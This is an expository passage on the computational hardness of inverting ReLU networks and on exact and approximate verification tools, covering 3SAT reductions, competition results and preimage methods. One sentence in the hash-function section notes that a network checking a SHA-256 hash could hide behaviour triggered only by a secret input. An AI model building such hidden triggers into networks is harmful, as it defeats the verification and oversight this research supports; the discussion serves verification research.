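The clause fails only if X₁ and X₂ are false and X₃ is true, and the neuron then outputs 3 − 2 = 1. In every other case at least one term is −1, so the three terms add up to at most 1 and the neuron outputs 0. The next layer adds up the clause neurons to count the failed clauses, so an input that produces 0 satisfies the formula. This proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network with inputs restricted to −1 and 1 can produce a given output.

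Lei and colleagues prove the same for a network with four layers and two outputs whose inputs can be any real numbers. The extra layers limit every input to the range from −1 to 1, and the second output adds up the absolute values, as in the subset-sum network. The target is zero for the first output, which counts failed clauses, and n for the second, where n is the number of variables. The published proof uses a single neuron to add up many ReLUs, which one neuron can't do. Giving each variable its own pair of neurons repairs the proof without adding a layer.

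Katz and colleagues had already used 3SAT in 2017 to argue that targeted search is NP-complete, representing false as 0 and true as 1. Their network was supposed to reject inputs that were not close to 0 or 1. It computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε and accepted x if the result was at most ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this test also accepts values midway between 0 and 1.

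Because of the error, setting every input to 1/2 appears to satisfy every formula, including those with no solution. The test gives 0 at x = 1/2, so the network accepts that value. The clause part of the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with 1 − x in place of x for a negated variable, and counts a clause as satisfied if the result is 1. The result is 1 when all three values are 1/2. Sälzer and Lange replace the test with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the proof in a later version of their paper.

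Sälzer and Lange then show how little a network needs for the search to be NP-hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough, with every input between 0 and 1. For n variables, the output is

|x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2| − (one penalty per clause),

and the target is n/2. The penalty for "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" is ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. No absolute value can exceed 1/2, and no penalty can be negative. The output therefore reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600 neurons.

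They also prove that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. The two nonzero numbers can be any fractions of the right sign, but the network then has eight layers and more than one output.

All these constructions prescribe an exact output, and some also limit the inputs. Froese and colleagues removed both conditions. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases ever produces a positive number, with every real input allowed. Their network has one input per node of a graph and computes

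f(x) = sum of wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all connected pairs of nodes.

This is the maximum-cut network from the last section with weights added, some of them negative. When every input is 0 or 1, f is the total weight of the connections between the nodes set to 0 and those set to 1. Other inputs can make f positive only if some input of 0s and 1s does too. For any threshold t, we can split the nodes into those with values above t and those below it. As t moves from the smallest input value to the largest, |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the range in which nodes i and j are on different sides. So f(x) is the sum of the weights of these splits, each multiplied by the length of its range. If f(x) is positive, at least one of the splits has a positive weight, and finding such a split is NP-hard.

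Without biases, dividing the input by any positive number divides the output by the same number, so if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Biases can shift the network so that the same holds near any other point. The problem is therefore equally hard for any fixed set of allowed inputs that contains a small ball. By contrast, for a bijection with a fast inverse, a partial target is hard to reach only if the inputs are restricted.

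### Why an approximate answer may not be easier

Finding even a nearly optimal input, which would be enough in many applications, can be hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard. This follows from the cut network, which outputs 0 when all inputs are equal, so its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is positive if some split has a positive weight and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the maximum would return a positive number whenever the maximum was positive, and so would solve the original problem.

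This result depends on where zero is. If we add a million to the output of a small cut network, every input comes within a tiny percentage of the maximum, but finding an input with an output above a million is as hard as finding one with a positive output was before. The absolute error in the output is a more useful measure than the percentage.

*MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds this error for two-layer networks with inputs between −1 and 1. The proof uses a known result about 3SAT, that satisfying noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses is NP-hard even if some assignment satisfies them all. Random guessing satisfies 7/8 on average, because a clause fails for only one of the eight combinations of its three variables. Li and colleagues build a network in which any input whose outputs are close enough to the target would give an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than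 7/8. So no polynomial-time algorithm can always get that close, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

The theorem only rules out efficient methods that get very close to the target. If every variable appears in at most B clauses, it rules out guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 1/(60B). It relies on a result that no efficient algorithm for 3SAT can guarantee to satisfy a fraction 7/8 + 5/√B of the clauses. That fraction is below 1 only if B is more than 1,600, so the error ruled out is less than 1/96,000, in a network whose target outputs are all 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within 1% of the target.

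### How much time a search must take

NP-hardness doesn't establish how fast the running time has to grow. An algorithm that takes 1.01^n steps is exponential, but with 1,000 inputs it would need only about 21,000 steps. Sharper bounds require stronger assumptions, such as the strong exponential time hypothesis. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves all formulas with n variables and k terms per clause in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If this is true, no algorithm can do much better than trying every assignment when the clauses are long.

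Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, adapt Lei and colleagues' networks to longer clauses by changing the bias of each clause neuron from −2 to −(k − 1). Under the strong exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, for any ε > 0, whether a network with n inputs can produce a given output. This holds for two-layer networks with inputs of −1 or 1 and for four-layer networks with real inputs. By this measure, the new networks are harder to invert than the subset-sum network, which a meet-in-the-middle search can invert in about 2^(n/2) steps.

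They prove similar bounds for getting within a given distance of the target. If the distance is the sum of the absolute errors, the bound is again about 2^n. It comes from the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. For ordinary Euclidean distance, they prove a bound of 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, under the weaker exponential time hypothesis. The size of c is unknown. If c were 0.01, the bound for 100 inputs would be only 2 steps, so this bound describes how the time grows but gives no guarantee for a particular network.

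Having few inputs helps, but only to a point. For a network with d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, checking every linear region takes a number of steps proportional to n^d for one hidden layer, n^(2d) for two, and so on, times a polynomial in the size of the network. Froese and colleagues (2025) show that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. Deciding whether a single layer is injective is easier in this respect, because the number of branches in the algorithm described earlier doesn't depend on n.

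The proof starts from the problem of finding k nodes in a graph, one of each of k colours, that are all connected to one another. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The network has one input per colour, which selects a node of that colour by equalling its number. If every input selects a node and the sum of every two inputs matches a connection in the graph, the output reaches its maximum of k + k(k − 1)/2. If the graph has no such group of nodes, the maximum is at least 1 lower. With three colours, solving the problem means telling whether the maximum is 6 or at most 5. The number of inputs depends only on the number of colours, so even a network with few inputs can encode a search through a large graph.

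Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. The folded line from the first section suggests how one input can be enough. Each fold doubles the number of pieces, so a deep network can use the binary digits of that input as a long list of separate choices.

### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some networks and targets, but those failures could be rare. For wide random networks, recovery requires only solving linear equations, as the last section showed.

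Cryptographers need functions that are hard to invert in nearly every case. A one-way function is quick to compute, but given only the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. If they do, then P and NP differ, but proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that they exist.

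Hash functions are the standard practical candidates. SHA-256 turns a message into 256 bits, and after more than two decades of attempts nobody has published a way to find a message for a given hash that is much faster than trying about 2^256 messages. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, because each logical operation on bits takes at most one ReLU:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
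- exactly one of a and b = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

SHA-256 needs on the order of 100,000 such operations for a short message. One more neuron can compare the result with a stored hash by computing ReLU(number of matching bits − 255), which is 1 if all 256 bits match and 0 otherwise. The network also has to check that its inputs are 0 or 1, because fractions could otherwise break the construction, much as they broke the first version of the proof by Katz and colleagues. For example, the third formula gives 1 when both a and b are 1/2.

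Finding an input for which this network outputs 1 means finding a message with the stored hash. If SHA-256 is one-way, this is infeasible for almost every hash of a randomly chosen message, even for somebody who can read all the weights. A developer could use the same method to give a network hidden behaviour that only a secret input triggers.

Reversibility doesn't weaken the hash either. In the block (a, b) → (a, b + h(a)), where h is the hash function, the complete output contains the message a. But if b is zero and we know only the second part of the output, h(a), we have to invert the hash to recover the message.

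Few networks compute a hash, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show that inverting a trained network is hard. Li and colleagues use their theorem to motivate MixCon, a training penalty that pulls the hidden activations of different inputs closer together to protect private data. In a test on artificial data, they used gradient descent to try to recover ten-number inputs from the activations of a hidden layer. The mean squared error was 1.92 without the penalty and 2.08 with it. The layer had only two neurons, so it erased most of the input in both cases. The difference in error is small, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

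### Proving that no input exists

Anyone can check an input that a successful search finds, but when no suitable input exists, there may be no short proof of that. A proof system that gave every such case a short, checkable proof would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, has proposed a weaker statement that might still be true. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states it for reversible circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. Let P(C) be the property that the circuit C never maps an input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n zeros. Looking for an input that violates P(C) is the targeted search from the block network, with part of the input fixed, part of the output prescribed and the rest free.

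We expect P(C) to be false for an ordinary circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, about one in 2^n of them also ends in n zeros, which gives 2^n solutions on average. The probability of no solution is then roughly e^(−2^n), or about 10^(−445) for n = 10.

For some circuits, P(C) is true for an obvious reason. If a circuit does nothing except flip the last bit, every input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in 1. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's conjecture turns this idea into a claim about checking. It says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice (a string of bits) and accepts or rejects them, such that:

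- for every circuit with P(C) true, V accepts some advice whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V rejects all advice

The algorithm may wrongly accept some circuits that have solutions, as long as these errors are rare among random circuits. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that a circuit has no solution, and because the conjecture allows these errors, it doesn't imply NP = coNP. The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the advice, so even if it is true, checking that a network never produces a dangerous output could remain infeasible in practice.

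One question in the discussion that followed was whether V should have to reject 99% of all random circuits or 99% of those for which P(C) is false. Jacob Hilton, who works at ARC, replied that either version was acceptable, because P(C) is very likely to be false for nearly all random circuits. He called this a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from truly random rearrangements of the strings. For this to follow, the assumption has to cover tests that run for exponential time, because the obvious test for P(C), trying inputs that end in zeros, takes about 2^n tries to detect that solutions are missing.

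Hilton also explained why the property has to be so improbable. Ten bits can encode 1,024 different statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and we shouldn't look for reasons why. P(C) is too improbable for this to happen. For example, if n = 20 and each circuit has 10,000 gates, where a gate can be any reversible operation on three of the 60 bits, there are fewer than 10^92,000 circuits. The probability of P(C) for each is about 10^(−455,000), so we would expect none of them to have the property by chance alone.

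Other researchers have since extended the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes using random neural networks instead of random circuits. This requires different inputs to have nearly independent outputs. Ordinary ReLU layers don't meet this requirement because, as the last section showed, each wide random layer brings the directions of different inputs closer together. If one input misses the target, the others are likely to miss it too because their outputs are similar, so the absence of a solution would be less of a coincidence.

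The outputs move together because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and so has a positive average output. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is about 0.4. Subtracting this average from every neuron's output keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular, which makes random networks with this shifted ReLU a better counterpart to random circuits.

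## Exact search by splitting on neuron states

The hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on many of the networks people use. Checking activation patterns one by one is slow because each linear program covers only one pattern. Exact solvers use calculations that rule out many patterns at once, and they split the problem into cases only where those calculations are too imprecise. Engineers built many of these solvers for verification, the task of proving that a network never does something dangerous. An input that meets the dangerous condition is called a counterexample.

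### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output. Suppose we know that z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every allowed network input. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always off and y = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and the solver doesn't need to split on it.

A neuron with a negative l and a positive u is unstable. For each unstable neuron, the solver adds a variable s that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

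y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. If s = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. So s records whether the neuron is on. Combining these inequalities with the network's matrices, the limits on the inputs and the condition on the output gives a mixed-integer program like the one Cui and colleagues used to test injectivity. Its solutions are exactly the inputs we are looking for, but choosing every s means choosing an activation pattern.

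The problem becomes a linear program if we let s take any value between 0 and 1. Take l = −1 and u = 3. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but s = 1/4 now allows any y up to 0.75. On a graph of y against z, the true values form a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (3, 3), and the relaxed program allows the whole triangle with these three corners. The top edge of the triangle is the line

y = u(z − l)/(u − l), or 3(z + 1)/4 in this case.

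The error is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l).

Every true solution also satisfies the relaxed program, so if the relaxed program has no solution, no input meets the condition. Solving one linear program has then ruled out every activation pattern. If the relaxed program has a solution, we run the network on the input from that solution to check whether it meets the condition. If it doesn't, the relaxation was too loose to decide, and the solver has to split the problem.

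### Two cases at a time

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and four neurons,

h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(−x − 1/2).

Its graph looks like the letter M, with peaks of height 1/2 at −1/2 and 1/2. Can the output reach 0.75?

The solver first bounds the input to each neuron. The values x and −x lie between −1 and 1, while x − 1/2 and −x − 1/2 lie between −1.5 and 0.5, so all four neurons are unstable. In the triangle relaxation, ReLU(x) can be as large as (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) as large as (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. At x = 0 the two subtracted neurons can be zero, so the relaxed output can reach 1. The real output there is 0, so the solver has found neither a solution nor a proof that none exists.

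The solver now splits on ReLU(x). If this neuron is on, x lies between 0 and 1. Then −x and −x − 1/2 can't be positive, so ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−x − 1/2) are off. The output becomes x − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2), and its relaxed maximum is 1/2. That is below 0.75, so the solver discards this case. The case in which ReLU(x) is off is symmetric, so the solver discards it too, which rules out all 16 combinations of on and off after checking only two cases.

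If we had asked for an output of at least 0.4, the linear program for the first case could have returned x = 1/2, and running the network would have confirmed that this input works.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the solver bounds all neurons, fixes the stable ones, relaxes the others and tests the relaxed problem. If the test is inconclusive, the solver splits one unstable neuron and repeats these steps on both cases. The search always ends because the relaxation is exact once every neuron is fixed, but in the worst case it visits every activation pattern.

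The order of the splits affects how much work the solver does. If it had started with ReLU(x − 1/2), the case where that neuron is off would have left x anywhere between −1 and 1/2. The relaxed maximum there is about 0.83, so the solver would have needed another split. When a network has only a few inputs, it can be better to split an input's range than to split on a neuron.

### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

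Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs. Its working solution may temporarily break the ReLU rule, for instance with z = −1 and y = 2. The solver repairs such pairs by changing z or y, and splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it several times. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

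The solver α,β-CROWN came first in both the 2025 and the 2026 competition. It encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines and combines these lines backwards through the network to get a linear bound on the output in terms of the input. This avoids solving a linear program for every case and takes little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for all of these values. Suppose the output is ReLU(z) − z, with z between −1 and 3. Its true minimum is 0. Setting α = 0 gives a lower bound of −3, and setting α = 1 gives 0. The solver adjusts α for each neuron by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof.

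The second parameter, β, uses the splits to tighten the bound. When a neuron is on, its z is at least zero, so adding βz to the output (with β ≥ 0) can't lower it. Any upper bound on the sum is therefore also an upper bound on the output. For example, if the output is −z and z lies between −1 and 3, then β = 0 gives the bound 1, while β = 1 gives 0, the true maximum when the neuron is on. With a single variable, we could just cut off the negative part of the range. When z depends on thousands of inputs, β lets us use the same information with little extra computation.

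Later versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove false solutions from the relaxation. For smaller networks, the solver also passes its bounds to a mixed-integer program. A recent extension, Clip-and-Verify, removes parts of a case that can't contain a solution. It cut the running time by more than half on a set of controller-stability problems, according to the α,β-CROWN team's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

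NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, takes an idea from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the part that caused it and skips every later combination that contains that part.

### Depth, small boxes and stable neurons

Bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer. Interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to compute them, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each number. Apply it to the folded line from the first section, g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), with x between 0.4 and 0.6:

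| Applications of g | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.4 | −2 to 2.4 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.8 | −7.6 to 4.8 |

The lower bound of 0.4 in the first row combines the smallest value of 2 ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 0.4, with the largest value of 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), which occurs at x = 0.6, although no single input produces both. Linear bounds account for the shared input and give the exact ranges in this small example, but they also lose precision in wide layers. Each triangle includes some outputs that the ReLU cannot produce for a given input. The next layer's bounds must include them, and wider bounds make larger triangles. If both bounds of a neuron double from −1 and 3 to −2 and 6, the largest error doubles from 0.75 to 1.5.

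A smaller set of allowed inputs avoids much of this. If x lies between 0.40 and 0.41, even interval arithmetic shows that all six neurons in the three copies of g are stable, so the network is a single affine function and the solver has nothing to split. If x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the second neuron of every copy is unstable. Many questions about image classifiers therefore concern tiny boxes of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness step out of 255 in each pixel.

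The same function can also be easy or hard depending on how the network computes it. Suppose z always lies between 1 and 3, so that a neuron with this input is stable and outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. At z = 2 the triangles allow each of them any value up to 0.5, so the relaxed result can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. A tool called Relusplitter destabilises neurons on purpose. It turns an existing network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, and the organisers of VNN-COMP use its networks to make old test problems more demanding.

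Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training loss includes bounds on the output over a box of inputs, so the network learns weights for which these bounds are tight. This often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues give results for α,β-CROWN on six classifiers trained this way. For each of 10,000 test images per classifier, the solver had 1,000 seconds to decide whether changing each pixel by up to a given amount could lead to a wrong answer.

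| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for all allowed changes | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
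| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Overall, the solver settled 95% of the 60,000 questions. On CIFAR-10, the larger box was easier than the smaller one, probably because training for the larger box pushes the network harder towards stable neurons. That would also help explain the network's much lower accuracy.

Because of the unanswered cases, these results don't show whether the standard CIFAR-10 network or the wide network is more robust to changes of up to 2/255. The standard network resists all allowed changes on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images, depending on how the unanswered cases turn out, and the wide network does so on between 60.3% and 74.6%.

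### What solvers handle in competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, which covered 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The organisers ran the tools on equally priced cloud computers, most of which had a single graphics card. For most benchmarks, the problems' time limits added up to at most six hours.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
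| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | about 20 minutes |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons may be stable. By contrast, the networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark have at most 35,000 parameters, but every input can vary between 0 and 1. These networks encode 100 random 3SAT formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, and half of the formulas have no solution. All the answers are known in advance, so the benchmark also tests whether the tools give correct ones.

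A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers rescale the points on every benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which means a tool can score 100 and still leave many problems unsolved. The tool in second place, vibecheck, combines most of the techniques described above. Its developers had the coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, came ninth. Entering every benchmark helped its total, but the result also suggests that many of the problems don't need a sophisticated search.

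A correct proof can fail to hold for the network as it runs, because many solvers reason about exact real numbers while a running network rounds its results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were outside the allowed limits by a small tolerance. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be marked correct, one by proving the original statement and the other by finding an input just outside the limits. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie strictly within the input limits. If a counterexample's output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the organisers didn't treat another tool's proof as refuted.

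It is harder to catch a tool that wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, because the error goes unnoticed unless someone finds one. The benchmark SoundnessBench therefore includes networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient searches are unlikely to find. A tool that reports a proof for one of these networks must be wrong.

### Describing every solution

One counterexample shows that a controller can fail, but finding every input that makes it fail requires the whole preimage of the dangerous outputs. For a small network, we can compute this preimage exactly by going through the linear regions. Each region contributes at most one polytope, and the preimage is the union of these polytopes.

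Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, tested an exact method of this kind on VCAS, a family of small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The task was to find all inputs for which a particular one of the nine possible advisories scores highest. On average, the exact preimage consisted of 131 polytopes and took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) to compute. The method could not handle the larger networks in their study.

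Earlier work by Marzari and others proved that computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. For example, if every clause of a logical formula joins two variables with "or" and no variable is negated, setting all the variables to true satisfies the formula, but counting the satisfying assignments is as hard as any problem in #P. Similarly, finding one solution for the folded line was easier than listing them all.

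Practical methods therefore approximate the preimage. An outer approximation contains every solution and possibly other inputs, so no input outside it can produce the chosen output. An inner approximation contains only solutions but may miss some.

INVPROP (Kotha et al., 2023) computes outer approximations. Ordinary bounds start from the allowed inputs and work forwards, so they also cover inputs whose outputs we don't care about. INVPROP uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on earlier layers. Suppose we want all x between 0 and 1 with g(x) ≥ 0.8. Ordinary forward bounds put x − 1/2 between −0.5 and 0.5, and the triangle for the second neuron has a largest error of 0.25. If t is that neuron's output, the condition is 2x − 4t ≥ 0.8. Because t ≥ 0, x must be at least 0.4. Because t ≥ x − 1/2, x can be at most 0.6. The neuron's input is therefore between −0.1 and 0.1, and the largest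 error falls to 0.05. In a larger network, the tighter triangles lead to tighter bounds elsewhere, and the method can repeat the process.

PREMAP extends this approach to inner approximations. It computes a linear lower bound on the output and keeps the inputs for which this bound meets the condition. For g(x) ≥ 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 1, the best linear lower bound is 0 everywhere, so at first no input qualifies. After a split at 0.5, g is linear on each side, and the method finds the intervals from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75, which together make up the preimage. In larger problems, PREMAP keeps splitting until its polytopes cover the desired share of the preimage. It estimates this share from random samples, but every input in its polytopes is guaranteed to be a solution.

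### Accepting a few wrong inputs

Marzari and colleagues give up that guarantee to run faster. Their method, RF-ProVe, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and records which ones produce an output that meets the condition. It then trains many small decision trees on these results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by repeatedly splitting it at a threshold on one input variable. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sampled input produced an output that met the condition.

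Such a box may look clean only because few samples fell into it. RF-ProVe therefore requires n samples from each box and accepts the box only if all of them meet the condition, with

n = ln(δ)/ln(R).

With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379. If less than 99.5% of a box were correct, the probability that 1,379 random samples all passed would be below 0.995^1379, or about one in a thousand. In a spacecraft landing task, leaving out this check raised the share of wrong inputs from 0.3% to 3.5%.

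| Task | Method | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 131 | 100% | none | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | none | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | none | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | none | 656 s |
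| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The target for Dubins rejoin, an aerospace control task, was 90% coverage, and only RF-ProVe reached it.

The one-in-a-thousand limit applies to each box separately, so if 1,000 candidate boxes all fell just short of 99.5%, about one would still pass on average. Marzari and colleagues also prove that the method covers most of the preimage, but the proof needs more than n × 2^(DN) random samples for trees of depth D and a network with N inputs. With the depth-5 trees they used, a network with four inputs would need over a billion samples. The coverage figures in the table come from random test samples and don't rely on this theorem.

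Sampling also can't prove that a preimage is empty. If a network accepts only one secret input, thousands of random samples would almost certainly all miss it, but branch and bound would eventually find it, though possibly after an infeasible amount of time.

An approximate preimage can still help produce an exact proof. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network V to mark the states from which a controller will stay safe. Whenever V(x) ≤ 0, the state x must be safe, and V must also be zero or less at the next state. Earlier training methods used gradient search to find states that break these rules, but the search often missed some. The developers therefore started a slow mixed-integer check too early and had to return to training when it found another violation.

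Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to map where the violations are. They check every sampled state before training on it, so a box that includes some non-violating states only wastes a little time. The final guarantee still comes from the mixed-integer solver. Certification took less time on all their test problems, and the certified regions were generally larger. They also used a certified network to override unsafe commands in a small racing car, and the car broke no safety limits in their tests. The guarantee assumes that the network used to model the car's motion is accurate throughout the certified region.

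### A predictor with a readable preimage

We can avoid searching for the preimage if we choose a model whose preimages have a simple form. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose such a model, called TRIO. It has Q components, each with a centre cᵣ, a base value βᵣ and a strictly increasing function φᵣ that starts at zero. Its output is

F(x) = the smallest of βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)) over all components r,

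where dᵣ(x) is the distance from x to the centre cᵣ. Each component learns its own way of measuring distance, which can stretch some directions more than others. The function φᵣ can be a neural network, as long as it is strictly increasing.

The output is the smallest of the component values, so it is at most t exactly when at least one component is. This lets us find all inputs with an output of at most t by treating each component separately. Component r meets the condition if dᵣ(x) ≤ φᵣ⁻¹(t − βᵣ), which describes a solid ellipsoid around its centre. If βᵣ is greater than t, the component contributes no inputs. The preimage is therefore a union of at most Q ellipsoids, and we find the size of each by solving one simple equation.

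For example, F(x) = min((x + 2)², 1 + (x − 1)²) has two components. Its output is at most 2 when x is within √2 of −2 or within 1 of 1, so the preimage is the two intervals from −3.41 to −0.59 and from 0 to 2. Only the first component can be as low as 0.5, so the preimage for outputs of at most 0.5 is the single interval from −2.71 to −1.29.

Optimising over the preimage is also easy. To minimise a linear function of the inputs, we use a formula to find the best point in each ellipsoid, then take the point with the lowest value, without searching over neuron states.

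Hess and Feuerriegel first tested TRIO on a standard function of two inputs whose preimages have several separate parts. They compared it with PREMAP2, a newer version of PREMAP, which analysed a ReLU network with about the same number of parameters. They scored each computed preimage by its overlap with the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. TRIO reached 0.96 in 0.01 seconds, while PREMAP2 reached 0.42 in 7 seconds and 0.80 in 228 seconds. These times don't include training.

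A second test used a series of functions, each oscillating more than the last. A smooth neural network was slightly more accurate than TRIO on the simplest function, with a typical error of 0.0017 compared with 0.0019. On the most complicated one, TRIO's error was 0.010, compared with 0.032 for the smooth network and 0.046 for a ReLU network.

The last test was to feed as much renewable power as possible into a simulated power grid at five points without overloading it. Each model was trained on simulations to predict the load, an optimiser chose the best inputs according to the model, and the simulator checked the result.

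| Model and optimiser | Power fed in | Safe in every run | Proven optimum for the model in every run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIO | 109.5 MW | yes | yes | 0.007 s |
| Smooth network, local search | 112.0 MW | yes | no | 0.22 s |
| ReLU network, mixed-integer solver | 113.5 MW | no | yes | 11.5 s |

Hess and Feuerriegel emphasise that only TRIO was both safe and provably optimal in every run. But its solutions are optimal only according to the model. The local search on the smooth network was also safe in every run and fed in about 2.4 MW more than TRIO.

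TRIO has a single output, and its preimages are unions of ellipsoids only for conditions of the form "at most t". An input that produces an output above t has to lie outside all the ellipsoids, and the formula doesn't help find such an input. A developer who knows in advance that large outputs matter can train the model on the negated values.

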